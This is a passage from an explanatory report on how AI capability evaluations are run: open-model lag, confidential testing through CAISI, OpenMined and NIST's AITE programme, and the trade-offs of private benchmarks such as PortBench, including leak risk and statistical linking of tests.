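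AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. It cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would soon match the large jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. GLM-5.3 followed in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview can. That would be a lag of about four months on this ability, though GLM-5.3 may not be as good at it. The researchers also work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

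### Letting outsiders use hidden data

A tester with private tasks and a developer with a private model each have reason not to share what they have with the other. Hospitals and companies have the same problem when they want to know how a model would perform on their confidential records.

CAISI's *Announcement* (2026) describes a research agreement, signed in March, with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for computing across organizations without pooling their data. CAISI and OpenMined will study how to run evaluations when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential, using OpenMined's PySyft and later tools. Such systems generally send an approved program to the data and release only the agreed result. The announcement gives aims but no results, so it is too early to say how well this works for tests of frontier models. Agents would be hard to test this way, because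 they run for hours and produce long transcripts that evaluators need to read.

A separate NIST division has started a programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in which the agency itself holds the data. NIST (2026) announced it in July. Data providers submit a task and an original dataset that nobody else can access. Model providers submit models, which NIST runs on the data. According to its *FAQs*, NIST protects the datasets and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't secret.

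NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests, all of which ask a model to interpret images:

| Subject | Number of trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Control of quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognizing public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost function, which weighs misses against false alarms |

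AITE started with results from one example model. In its road map, NIST (2026) plans four phases, eventually covering hundreds of tasks, datasets or domains. Participation is voluntary, and NIST will publish each model's name and scores with measures of uncertainty. It warns that, for now, the results shouldn't be expected to carry over to new data and tasks, so AITE is more a trial of a method than a source of evidence about frontier models.

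Developers can learn something about a hidden test from its scores. If a developer submits twenty equally good versions of a model, the best score will be partly luck, as with the best of twenty prompts. With a 20 percent error rate, luck would raise the best score by about 7.5 points on a test of 100 independent trials, but by less than one point on a test of 10,000. NIST also posts results for every system submitted, so readers could see the other nineteen scores.

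### What secrecy costs

Readers have to trust scores from private benchmarks because they can't check the tests themselves. In May, CAISI said it planned to publish an in-depth description of PortBench, but its July assessment still described the benchmark in two sentences. An outside team can't judge whether the benchmark's programs are typical of real work or whether its hidden test cases reject valid solutions.

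GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench shows why access to a benchmark matters. CAISI's own assessment reported 21.4 percent, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3, published six days later, reported 24 percent without explaining the change. Because ExploitBench is public, others can run it and look for the cause. PortBench is not public, so if one of its scores changed without explanation, outsiders could only ask CAISI why.

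Faults also last longer when fewer people can look for them. Suppose each person who works with a test has a 5 percent chance of noticing a particular wrong answer. An internal team of five would have a 23 percent chance of finding it, while a hundred outside users would almost certainly find it.

A private test becomes less private each time evaluators run it on a developer's servers, because the developer receives every task. CAISI tested American models through cloud services but downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers. AISI also avoided the Chinese developers' own services. This protects the tasks from Chinese developers, but any leak is then more likely to help American models, which could widen the measured gap between the two groups. There is no sign in the published reports that this has happened. The risk is smaller when evaluators keep the grading material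 to themselves, as they can with PortBench's test cases, because the developer then sees the questions but not the answers.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were due for release. They ran only a selective set of cyber evaluations "due to the specifics" of how the model was hosted, and they don't say whether this was to protect private tasks.

Replacing a leaked or saturated test is expensive. Zero Energy, for example, took AISI five months to build.

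### Keeping a private test trustworthy

Both institutes already use older tests to connect new results with past ones. AISI uses its fixed set of 70 narrow tasks. CAISI includes results from six older benchmarks, such as Cybench and MMLU-Pro, in its ability estimates so it can compare models that were never given the same test.

The calculation works through a model that took both. Suppose model A solves 50 percent of an old test and model B solves 80 percent, so B has four times A's odds. On a new, harder test, B solves 40 percent and model C solves 70 percent, so C has 3.5 times B's odds. Then

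$$\frac{\text{odds}_C}{\text{odds}_A} = 3.5 \times 4 = 14$$

Each link adds uncertainty. If the standard error of each comparison is 0.3 in log-odds, the 95 percent interval for the final figure runs from about 6 to 32. The method also assumes that both tests measure the same ability and that the shared tasks stay equally hard. A leaked task will seem to get easier with each new model, which exaggerates progress. Evaluators can drop tasks from the link if their difficulty has fallen much faster than that of the others.

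Public tests remain useful alongside private ones because testers can check their set-up by reproducing the developer's published scores, which they can't do on a private test with no outside results. CAISI made this check for both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

Limited sharing is also established practice. A March 2026 NIST presentation lists agreements with organizations including METR, RAND and Scale AI. These agreements give CAISI access to private benchmarks and let it share versions it has improved. Partners can then find faults in the tasks without making them public, though each additional partner could leak them.

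Other remedies are still only proposals for CAISI's private capability tests. CAISI could publish a few unscored sample tasks from PortBench so that outsiders could judge their quality. It could also replace part of the set each year and publish the retired tasks with their transcripts, so that others could check old results. Both would use up expensive tasks, and samples would reveal the format to developers who wanted to tune for it. NIST plans to add harder tasks to AITE as models improve, which addresses saturation but not leaks.

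An independent audit would reveal less. A few outside experts could inspect a random sample of tasks under a confidentiality agreement, regrade some answers and publish the error rate. If they checked 60 tasks and found no faults, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of all tasks were faulty.
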